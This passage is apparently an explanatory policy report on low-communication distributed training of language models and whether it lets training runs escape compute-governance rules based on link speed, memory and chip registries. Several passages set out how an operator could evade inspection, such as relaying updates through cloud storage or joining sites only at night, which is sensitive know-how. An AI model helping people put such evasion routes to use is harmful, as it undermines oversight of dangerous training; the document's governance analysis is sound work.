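The 2023 experiments were small. In the main one, eight groups trained a model with 150 million weights and exchanged updates every 500 steps, for 128 rounds. Douillard and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. A standard run with the same computation and number of steps, but a batch eight times as large, reached 15.30. Another standard run did better than DiLoCo, reaching 14.72, by spending the same computation on eight times as many steps, but it took eight times as long.

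The interval between exchanges mattered surprisingly little. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and increased perplexity by 2.9%.

### Spreading out the exchange

The original method lowers the average data rate but not the peak, because all the groups stop at the end of a round and send everything at once. In the Llama example, each group would have to send about 200 GB. To do that in the time of a single training step, each group would need a link of about 33 GB/s, a hundred times the average rate.

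*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes to avoid these peaks. It divides the model's layers into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time, on a staggered schedule. The groups continue training for a few steps while a fragment is in transit, then blend the result into their weights, which have changed in the meantime. They also send each number with only four bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, but still add the numbers up at 32 bits. This compression did no visible harm in tests on models with up to billions of weights.

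In a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s kept the accelerators busy 95% of the time, while standard training needed 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Larger models did not need much faster links, because each of their steps takes longer and leaves more time to send data. But the simulation covered only timing, and the training experiments used only two groups.

The changes also depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the second change by itself, exchanging the whole model while training continued for five steps. In two runs with 1.5 billion weights, the loss rose out of control after about 500 and 900 steps. The likely explanation is that exchanging the model in fragments keeps training stable when updates arrive late. Savings from different papers therefore don't necessarily multiply, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledged when they combined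 two such savings into their 10,000-fold allowance.

### Sending only the largest changes

A group can also leave most of its update out. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a large run that did this with a method called SparseLoCo. Each group divides its update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using two bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. The compression factor is:

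(4,096 × 32 bits) / (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The numbers that a group leaves out are not lost. It stores them and adds them to its next update, a technique called error feedback:

amount to send = compressed version of (0.95 × leftover + new change)

new leftover = 0.95 × leftover + new change − amount sent

A weight that changes slightly in the same direction every round therefore builds up a large enough leftover to be among the 64 that the group sends. The factor of 0.95 gradually shrinks old leftovers, because they were calculated from earlier versions of the model.

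The factor of 146 is relative to 32-bit numbers, so it is 73 relative to the 16-bit numbers used elsewhere in these estimates. The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, so each one sent about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step. This reduction, achieved in a run with more than 70 billion weights, is about a fifth of Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold allowance.

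Incoming traffic shrank much less. Different groups select different numbers, and in this design each group downloads every group's update and does the averaging itself. With 20 groups, downloads shrink only about 110-fold, and the saving falls as more groups join.

### Training without waiting for the slowest group

In all these methods, the groups still start each round together, so one slow or broken group, called a straggler, delays the others. The method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this shared schedule. Each group trains continuously and regularly reports how many steps it has completed and how many tokens it has processed. A central program running on ordinary processors collects one fragment of the model at a time from the groups that are ready. It averages these fragments, giving more weight to groups that have processed more tokens, and sends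 back the result. A group that breaks down misses some updates, then catches up when it returns.

Google tested this on eight groups, using two kinds of TPU. The slowest group ran 18% slower than the fastest, and Google then added a further 10% random variation in speed.

| When the central program averages | Time spent on useful work | Text benchmarks (average) | Image benchmarks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
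| After all eight groups report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| As soon as one group reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| After one group reports, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Averaging as soon as one group was ready kept every accelerator busy but produced a clearly worse model. Waiting briefly before averaging fixed this without leaving accelerators idle, because the groups kept computing during the wait.

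The method is also meant for sites so large that something is always broken. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, there is a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. In a simulation of this failure rate, a standard run that could drop the failed parts and carry on spent 58% of its time on useful work, while a run split into eight decoupled groups spent 88%. The resulting models, each with 5 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens, scored almost the same. The experiments used thousands of real chips at most, and the researchers imitated the failures by discarding part of each batch.

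Groups of accelerators can also join a training run temporarily. In one experiment, up to 12 groups joined four permanent ones at intervals, to imitate accelerators that are free only at night. With all 12, the run finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for standard training with the same extra chips. A site could therefore contribute for a few hours at a time, and inspectors would be less likely to catch it on a random visit.

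### How much quality do separate groups lose?

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them cancels some of what each has learned. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms the final model. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion weights, using one to eight groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps. Every model got 20 tokens of text per weight, whether trained with DiLoCo or in the standard way.

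The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was with DiLoCo. A negative number means that DiLoCo did better.

| Weights | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

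Training with more groups gave worse results, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. Charles and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo improves relative to standard training with scale. At the three largest model sizes, DiLoCo with two groups beat standard training, as their formulas had predicted.

The results for four groups are less encouraging. The fitted curves for four groups and standard training cross at roughly 4 billion weights, so four groups should have been ahead at 10 billion. Instead, they stayed about 0.3% behind at all three of the largest sizes, possibly because Charles and colleagues tuned the settings carefully only up to 2.4 billion weights and used predicted settings above that.

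The first column shows that DiLoCo beat standard training even with a single group, because the outer optimizer is useful even when there are no other groups to communicate with. Part of the good result for two groups comes from this improvement, which a developer with one well-connected site could also get. At 10 billion weights, four groups were about 0.5% behind one group using DiLoCo.

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to its fitted curve, standard training would have reached the same loss as the eight groups at 2.4 billion weights with about 20% less computation. For four groups at 10 billion weights, the reduction is about 6%.

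DiLoCo also tolerates larger batches than standard training, which got worse quickly when Charles and colleagues enlarged the batch. By their formula, the best total batch for eight groups is about twice that for one. A run with larger batches needs fewer steps and so fewer exchanges.

The study also simulated the link speeds that much larger models would need. For Llama 3.1 405B with steps of 26 seconds, standard training needed about 127 Gbit/s to keep the accelerators busy half the time. DiLoCo needed 2 Gbit/s with 100 steps between exchanges, and 0.7 Gbit/s with 300. In the real experiments, larger models lost less quality than smaller ones when the groups exchanged updates less often, which suggests that such long intervals may be acceptable. But those experiments did not include a model of that size trained with DiLoCo.

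### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest collaborative, globally distributed training run, by both computation and model size. Its participants used ordinary internet connections. Google's synchronous training of Gemini across several data centres was far larger, but it used fast private links.

The model has 72.7 billion weights, all of which process every token. It trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out at:

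6 × (72.7 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators could join, and the project rewarded contributors through a blockchain. Since the participants didn't know or trust one another, a validator checked whether each update lowered the model's loss on samples of text, and whether it lowered the loss more on the participant's assigned text than on other text. A participant who had copied someone else's update would probably fail the second check. At most 20 updates counted in any round.

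The earlier INTELLECT-1, from the company Prime Intellect, makes a useful comparison because it used a version of DiLoCo with much less compression.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 72.7 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Total computation | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Groups | Up to 14, with 8 H100s each | Up to 20, with at least 8 B200s each |
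| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 30 |
| Computing time per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Exchange time per round | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | 94.5% |

The 70-second exchange time for Covenant-72B is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. With 146-fold compression, one update is about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mbit/s takes 2.4 minutes, and downloading 20 of them at 500 Mbit/s takes almost 11 minutes. Finishing the downloads in 70 seconds would require about 4.5 Gbit/s. If the participants had only 500 Mbit/s and couldn't compute during the exchange, they would have spent about 60% of their time computing rather than 94.5%.

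Even so, the data rates were very low for a model of this size. Over a full round of about 21 minutes, each group sent an average of 12.5 Mbit/s and received an average of 250 Mbit/s. The cap of 1 Mbit/s in each direction that Scher and Thiergart propose would still have stretched each round to more than three days.

The 94.5% also leaves out two kinds of waste. First, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, but only 16.9 of the updates counted, so the project discarded almost a third of them. This waste comes from working with strangers, and a single operator with several sites could avoid most of it. Second, the accelerators ran well below their rated speed. A group of eight processed about 390,000 tokens every 40 seconds, which works out to roughly 540 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator. That is just over a fifth of the rated speed, if a B200 is about 2.5 times as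 fast as an H100. Meta achieved about 40% of the rated speed when training Llama 3.1 405B.

Lidin and colleagues compared the finished Covenant-72B with two models that developers had trained in ordinary data centres. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, and LLM360's K2, with 65 billion weights, scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, Llama 2 84.3% and K2 82.9%. A last phase of training on 14 billion tokens of better text had raised Covenant-72B's MMLU score from 62.5%. The comparison models are old, with Llama 2 dating from 2023, and the training texts were different. The results show that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size, but they can't isolate how much performance is lost by training this way.

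Another run of this kind, Psyche Consilience, worked less well. It trained a model with 40 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens, using about 60% as much computation as Covenant-72B. The model scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing between four answers. The run used a different communication-saving method, DeMo, but also a different mixture of text, so DeMo may not have caused the low score.

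Covenant-72B also shows that an inspector might see little of such a run in the network. Each participant uploaded its updates to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there, so they never connected to one another directly. A search for links between the sites would have found only each site's ordinary internet connection to a storage company.

### Two distant clusters on one slow link

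Two well-equipped clusters are a more realistic case for a company or government than 20 volunteers. Suppose an operator wanted to train a model with 32 billion weights across two clusters 15,000 km apart, connected by a 25 Gbit/s link.

A complete 16-bit update for a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which takes about 20 seconds to send at 25 Gbit/s. Standard training sends an update at every step, so it would spend most of its time waiting for data unless each step were very long. With 100 steps between exchanges, the transfer would average only 0.2 seconds per step. Distance adds much less delay than sending the data, because light in fibre takes about 0.15 seconds to make the round trip.

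Model quality is also easiest to maintain with two groups, since Charles and colleagues found no loss of quality with two groups in their larger models. Such a run would need about 2.5 trillion tokens to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B, if the model used all its weights for every token.

### How far is this from frontier training?

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation needed to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion training tokens imply about 10²⁵ FLOP. If frontier runs have grown fourfold a year from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, they now use around 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 300 times as much as Covenant-72B. A single isolated pod of 128 H100s could perform 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days, almost as much as Covenant-72B used.

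The gap may be closing slowly. Covenant-72B was eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. If frontier training grew fourfold a year, it would have grown less than sixfold in that time. Two runs are too few to establish a trend.

The largest direct comparison between DiLoCo and standard training is Google's test, which trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10²² FLOP. A frontier run uses about 5,000 times as much computation and differs in other ways too, so expecting DiLoCo to work as well there requires extrapolating far beyond this test.

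The effect of using many groups also has to be extrapolated. By Epoch AI's estimate, mentioned earlier, training with eight groups loses a third of the computation, and training with 10,000 loses a factor of six. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo runs gives similar results when converted into computation: a loss of 39% with eight groups, a factor of about three with the 128 pods of the example site, and almost nine with 10,000 groups. This formula may be too pessimistic because it ignores their finding that the penalty shrinks in larger models. But none of their runs had more than eight groups.

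Douillard and colleagues tried 64 groups in 2023, and perplexity was barely better than with eight, even though the run used eight times as much computation. This is weak evidence of a hard limit, because the model probably had little left to gain from more text with any method. It had only 150 million weights and had processed about 2 trillion tokens by the end.

Covenant-72B partly tests Epoch AI's estimate. With an average of 17 groups, the estimate implies that the run was worth about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP of standard training, roughly half of what LLM360 used for K2. Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of seven benchmarks and lost on four, mostly by small margins. This suggests a smaller penalty than Epoch AI expected, but it doesn't refute the estimate, because better training text could easily make up for a twofold difference in computation.

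### Every group has to hold the whole model

Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between groups but not the memory each group needs. Training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 6.5 TB for Llama 3.1 405B. A pod of 128 H100s has 10.2 TB of memory. DiLoCo also has to store the shared weights from the previous round and the outer optimizer's momentum. At 32 bits per value, these add 3.2 TB, which would leave almost no room for activations.

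Developers can keep most of this extra data out of the accelerators' memory. In Streaming DiLoCo, the accelerators need the extra data for only one fragment at a time, and the rest can stay in the servers' ordinary memory. For a model with 100 billion weights, Douillard and colleagues calculate that this reduces the extra accelerator memory from 66% to about 2%. Lidin and colleagues moved the error-feedback data out of the accelerators during computation, which helped to fit a model with 72.7 billion weights into a group of eight accelerators.

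Each group still needs the basic 16 bytes of memory per weight. A model with 1.6 trillion weights, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need 25.6 TB in every group, or at least 320 H100s before counting activations. An operator with smaller pods could split each copy of the model across several pods, but those pods would then have to exchange activations at every step, which requires much faster links than DiLoCo does.

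## Do low-communication methods escape rules that define a cluster by its links?

Several rules and proposals define a cluster partly by the speed of its links, because large-scale training used to need fast links. Under such a definition, the groups of chips in one low-communication run may count as separate clusters, each too small to require reporting.

### Four definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) instructed the US Commerce Department to make owners of large clusters report the clusters' location and computing power. The department proposed detailed rules (Federal Register, 2024), but President Trump revoked the order four months later, in January 2025. Scher and colleagues define much smaller clusters in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A US export rule of October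 2022 applied a similar link-speed test to individual chips.

| Rule | Size | Link speed | Location | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 100 Gbit/s | A single data centre | All three conditions |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | More than 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 300 Gbit/s | No condition | Both conditions |
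| Export rule for chips (2022) | Performance score of at least 4,800 | At least 600 GB/s | No condition | Both conditions |
| Draft agreement (2025, since revised) | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or more memory than 16 H100s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers | The same place | The size condition, plus shared location, fast links or joint work |

Later accounts give different link speeds for the order. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 100 Gbit/s, which matches the order's text. Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s for both the order and the proposal, but only the proposal used that figure.

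How each rule combines its conditions matters more than the exact speed. Under the order and the proposal, a site with a slow network fell outside the definition, however many accelerators it had. Under the draft agreement, accelerators that are in the same place or work on the same task count as one cluster even if their links are slow, so the example site with its 128 isolated pods would be a single cluster.

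### What the order and the proposal covered

About 101,000 H100s have a combined rated speed of 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits. The order didn't specify a precision, so an owner counting 8-bit operations would reach the threshold with about half as many. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The order also required developers to report models trained with more operations than that. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the proposal's thresholds.

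Both texts apply to machines that are "transitively connected" at the stated speed, so a chain of fast links is enough. Neither explains how to measure that speed. If a regulator looked at each link separately, the largest training networks could fall outside the definition, since OpenAI's eight-plane networks use links of exactly 100 Gbit/s and Nvidia's four-plane design uses links of 200 Gbit/s. If the regulator instead counted the bandwidth available to each accelerator, those networks would qualify. But Meta's Llama 3 cluster would then split into separate pods, because each accelerator had only about 57 Gbit/s between pods.

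A rule that added up each server's bandwidth would cover all these networks. But a site might still train a large model below the limit without low-communication methods. If communication fully overlaps with computation, the example site loses no capacity until its links fall below about 8 Gbit/s per accelerator, or 64 Gbit/s for a server with eight. Low-communication training needs far less bandwidth than that.

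The order covered only clusters in a single data centre and therefore excluded training across several sites, which Google was already doing. The proposal dropped this condition, so two sites joined by a fast enough fibre link could have counted as one cluster. However, its text still referred to "data center networking", and an operator might have argued that this term did not cover a long-distance link.

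Under both texts, developers also had to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, whatever network they used. A developer that spread a run over many small clusters would have avoided reporting the hardware but would still have had to report the model. The order was weaker for foreign customers who rented American cloud computers. Its interim test covered their models only if training both required 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster that met the full definition, so it would not have covered a run spread over several data centres, whatever its size.

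### The link-speed test that Nvidia designed around

The 2022 export rule shows how quickly a manufacturer can respond to a limit on links. It applied to chips that could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's guide, *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The rule covered only chips that also had a performance score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

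A chip that fell below either limit escaped the rule. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* reports that hundreds of thousands of them went to China and that they performed almost as well as the originals in real AI work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, also came to regard such chips as nearly comparable for training.

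The agency dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Its new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old criteria with simpler ones. A chip could be controlled for its total performance or for its performance density, which relates performance to the chip's size. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, another law firm's guide, explains that the density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips.

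This limit failed because it was too high to affect ordinary training much, and the slower chips still had fast links. Low-communication training had nothing to do with it. The case is therefore evidence against high limits on link speed, but it provides little evidence about a limit thousands of times lower.

The 2022 controls also defined a supercomputer, without mentioning links. JD Supra, a legal news site, quotes the definition as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing capacity, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,200 cubic metres). A petaflop here is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Slower cables don't help an operator avoid this definition, but spreading the machines out might. In a comment included in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule, a company warned that an operator could start with a system below the threshold and quietly upgrade it later,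 so a supplier couldn't rely on a statement made at the time of sale.

### Sixteen accelerators and 25 Gbit/s

The draft agreement's size limit is thousands of times lower than the order's. Scher and colleagues list examples that would exceed it, such as a single Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 accelerators or three servers of eight H100s each in one building. Owners would have to put such clusters under monitoring. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP.

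The notes to an earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explain the choice of 16. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster below the limit could therefore run small experiments but would take impractically long to complete a banned run. The limit also avoids affecting hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

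A lower limit would be harder to enforce. According to the notes, data centres with 100,000 accelerators are easy to find, and those with 10,000 are probably easy. It is unclear how easy it is to find those with 1,000, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The notes say a limit of 16 accelerators would probably be challenging to enforce, but could later be lowered to eight.

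MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the 25 Gbit/s limit is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that nobody would exceed by accident, but that would still stop people from linking unmonitored clusters together to train a dangerous model.

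Low-communication training undermines the second aim. The two-year estimate holds only if each cluster works alone, and several clusters can now share a training run over connections well below 25 Gbit/s. The draft still covers such a run, because its definition includes accelerators "networked to perform workloads together" at any speed. But as MIRI says, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Inspectors who found one small cluster would have to prove that it was working with others, and its owner could deny it.

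### What Rahman's simulation assumes

Rahman, who also works at MIRI, simulated training across clusters below the draft's original registration limit. Such runs could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, but the hardware cost would rise from a few million dollars at the lowest threshold to several billion at the highest.

The simulation estimates efficiency and cost, not the chance of getting caught. It starts with the number of operations the accelerators perform and reduces it for each source of inefficiency:

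equivalent computation = operations performed × E₁ × E₂ × E₃

E₁ is the fraction left after the loss from exchanging updates only occasionally, E₂ after the loss from compression, and E₃ after the loss from averaging many copies of the model. If the operator splits each copy across several clusters, a fourth factor accounts for the loss from compressing activations.

Rahman's estimates of the first two losses are small, at about 2–10% from infrequent exchanges and 1% from compression. The third factor has the largest effect in most of the results. It ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, where 85% of the computation is wasted.

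This factor is the most important and the least tested for large runs. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, but the projections apply them to as many as 250 times more copies. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of this kind, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the computation in the largest projection.

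The evidence is much better at the lowest threshold. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be only about twice as large as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B wasn't an exact test of the draft's limit, because each group had at least eight B200s, or about 20 H100-equivalents, and would have needed to register. But the difference is small enough that the draft's concern is reasonable. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be about twenty times as large as Covenant-72B.

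Rahman acknowledges large uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP, particularly for runs that split a model across clusters. In one case with 2,000 clusters, more cautious values for the harm from compressing activations reduce the result by 49%. Rahman regards the broader conclusion, that such runs can pass the thresholds, as robust.

### Passing a threshold without matching the frontier

The compute thresholds count operations, but developers care about model quality, so the simulation makes a second adjustment for models that are too small for the amount of computation. Small clusters have little memory, so the operator has to train a small model on far more text than is ideal. The loss of quality is severe for the largest runs. Rahman estimates that the run with the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model only as good as a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would.

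If frontier runs now use around 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about an eighth of the frontier. Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" is therefore much less secure than the conclusion about thresholds. But the adjustment may be too harsh, because developers often choose a small model and train it on extra text to make it cheaper to run. The formula behind the adjustment also comes from training runs of at most 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman notes that the error could go in either direction.

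Another weak point is Rahman's assumption that the operator never has to repeat text. Rahman says that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, but the published results imply more. Dividing the operations in the largest run by 6 FLOP per weight for each token gives about 235 trillion tokens, seven times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. An operator could repeat text or generate more with another model, but the simulation includes neither the diminishing returns from repetition nor the extra computation needed for generation.

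The simulation also allows 740 days for each run, Rahman's time limit under a strict agreement. Rahman argues that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but this is hard to reconcile with the published results, which show the cheapest hardware that reaches each threshold in the full 740 days. In six months, the same hardware would complete only about a quarter of the computation. To reach the same threshold, the operator would need at least four times as much hardware, and probably more, since adding clusters lowers efficiency.

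Another simplification is that all clusters finish each round together. Google's experiments with decoupled groups suggest that this matters little.

Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. Rahman usually expects methods to work less well beyond the sizes at which researchers have tested them, and future methods may be better. For example, the original simulation assumed 16-fold compression, but Covenant-72B later achieved 146-fold with little apparent harm.

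Even if all the projections are right, companies have little reason to train this way unless they want to avoid oversight. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary broadband would cost about three times as much as one on a single large cluster.

### Do network-based rules have a future?

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan expect low-communication methods to make large runs easier to split up and harder to detect. Monitoring how much data each part exchanges, and with which internet addresses, might reveal that the parts are connected. But if the operator used several cloud companies, those companies would have to share information.

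They also distinguish two situations that a law would have to treat differently. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates accelerators in several places, so a regulator can hold it responsible for all of them. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute accelerators without anyone in charge, so a law that requires a cluster's owner to register it would have no obvious owner to apply to. Nobody has yet trained a model in a fully decentralised way, but several projects aim to.

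Still, Kryś and colleagues don't think controls on hardware have become pointless. The new methods change how developers can use computing power, but don't reduce the amount they need. Companies with the most accelerators can also adopt any method that works well for developers with fewer. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could pay more attention to the networking equipment inside servers and to the speed of accelerators' memory. This suggestion fits DiLoCo, which leaves the heavy traffic within each group of accelerators unchanged.

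Others are more sceptical. Ansari reports that Ramiah and colleagues consider the long-term value of networking limits increasingly questionable, because large-scale training can now work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between groups. Mueller goes further, arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over distributed computing in general, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale.

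The hundredfold reduction in traffic is a serious objection to some limits but not others. Ansari describes a proposal, originally from a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, to limit each chip to less than 1 GB/s outside an approved pod. That is 8 Gbit/s, which might not slow the example site even without the new methods. Scher and Thiergart propose a cap of 1 Mbit/s, which already takes into account a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic.

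Scher and Thiergart think the gap between the amount of data sent as gradients and as tokens will probably persist. Covenant-72B supports their view so far, since its training would have run extremely slowly under their cap. But the gap could narrow as accelerators produce text faster and methods such as LoRA reduce the data that training has to send. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which limits would prevent frontier training while allowing other high-performance computing.

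### Monitored sites and undeclared clusters

Much of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish declared sites from undeclared clusters. At a declared site, inspectors know where the accelerators are, can measure every link out of a pod, and can cap those links at 1 Mbit/s, far below ordinary broadband. Nobody inspects or caps an undeclared cluster, so its owner can buy any connection the local internet provider offers. The average American connection can send 57 Mbit/s and receive 310 Mbit/s, according to figures Rahman cites.

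Rahman's simulation concerns undeclared clusters, so it doesn't show that a severe cap at a monitored site would fail. Its results suggest that slow links remain a serious obstacle. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, reducing each cluster's connection from 100 to 10 Mbit/s raises the cost about ninetyfold, and the proposed cap is a tenth of that lower speed. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a monitored pod may be much larger than the simulated clusters and could do more training by itself.

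Rahman nevertheless rejects caps on internet bandwidth as a way to stop undeclared clusters. A government wouldn't know which broadband customers owned accelerators, and there are too many customers to audit, so it would have to slow connections for everyone. Anyone who spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on accelerators can easily afford a faster connection, and a cap low enough to matter would leave ordinary households with far slower connections than they have now. Low-communication training would also keep working at somewhat lower speeds, though less efficiently. Rahman expects even less from monitoring internet traffic, most of which is encrypted.

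A severe cap can therefore remain effective against low-communication methods where inspectors control the links, but a definition based on link speed does little to help find undeclared hardware. To find it, Rahman recommends measures that depend much less on the network.

| Measure | Expected effect on private groups | Expected effect on governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
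| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments rather than results of the simulation.

### Counting memory as well as speed

The draft's original definition measured clusters only by computing speed. Some older accelerators have as much memory as an H100 but are much slower, so an operator could stay below the limit with more than three times the memory of 16 H100s. The extra memory let each cluster hold a larger model, which avoided some of the worst losses in the simulation.

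Scher and colleagues have since added a second test, under which a cluster must also register if its accelerators have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. With AdamW's usual 16 bytes per weight, this is enough to train a model with 80 billion weights. Rahman estimates 91 billion, down from 240 billion under the old definition. To train a larger model without registering, the operator would have to split it across clusters and send activations between them at every step.

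MIRI estimated in April 2026 that adding the memory test would nearly double an evader's costs. Rahman's paper, from May, gives an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In both estimates, the operator would need about five times as many clusters. The test therefore makes evasion more expensive but doesn't prevent it. It also counts only the accelerators' own memory, and developers can keep some of the data structures used in training in a server's ordinary memory.

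The test does not hinder runs that were already possible with small models. In the simulation, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁴ FLOP used clusters within the new memory limit. The test helps mainly against larger runs, which would need more clusters and therefore more purchases, buildings and staff that investigators could notice.

Rahman expects little inconvenience for anyone else, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 GB of memory, but this is less true of newer hardware. Rahman's figures for Nvidia's GB200 rack imply that eight of its accelerators have about 1,540 GB of memory and the speed of 18 H100s, so a single server with eight of them would exceed the limits on both memory and speed. As chips improve, a fixed limit will apply to smaller and smaller machines, and more owners will have to register unless the treaty's administrators raise the limit.

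### Finding the chips and the people

A chip registry would record who owns each accelerator from manufacture to destruction. This works against distributed training, which is less efficient and so needs more accelerators. Very few companies can make advanced chips, which also helps. Ansari considers a registry feasible in the near term, but warns that this advantage may fade if more countries learn to make such chips.

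Response times could also help to prove where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. If many chips stopped responding, investigators would have a reason to look for them.

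Older chips are the main gap. Rahman notes that many of them lack the firmware these checks need, and that an operator can combine different kinds of accelerators in one run. Small omissions from a registry also matter. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents and the registry missed 1% of them, those 100,000 could perform 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation, before any losses from working in separate groups. Someone would still have to gather them secretly, but a registry would have to be nearly complete to rule out large runs by a government that had hidden some of its chips in advance. It could hardly rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because that takes so few accelerators.

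The draft's rules for individual chips are also fairly lenient. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. The notes assume that few loose chips would remain once governments had catalogued all the clusters. If low-communication training works as well as Rahman projects, stricter tracking of individual sales may be necessary.

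Whistleblowers could help immediately, without new hardware. People have to buy, install and repair the accelerators at every location, and any of them might report the operation. Rahman proposes protecting and rewarding people who report unauthorised training runs. The proposal is modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which protects people who report financial crimes and pays them 10–30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Rahman reports the US Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports.

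Whistleblowing protects best against very large operations. MIRI imagines technicians visiting tens of thousands of sites, which would be hard to keep secret. But a run just above 10²⁴ FLOP might need only a few trusted people. Whistleblowing is also less reliable when a government runs the operation, because another country's rewards and legal protections may not reach the people involved.
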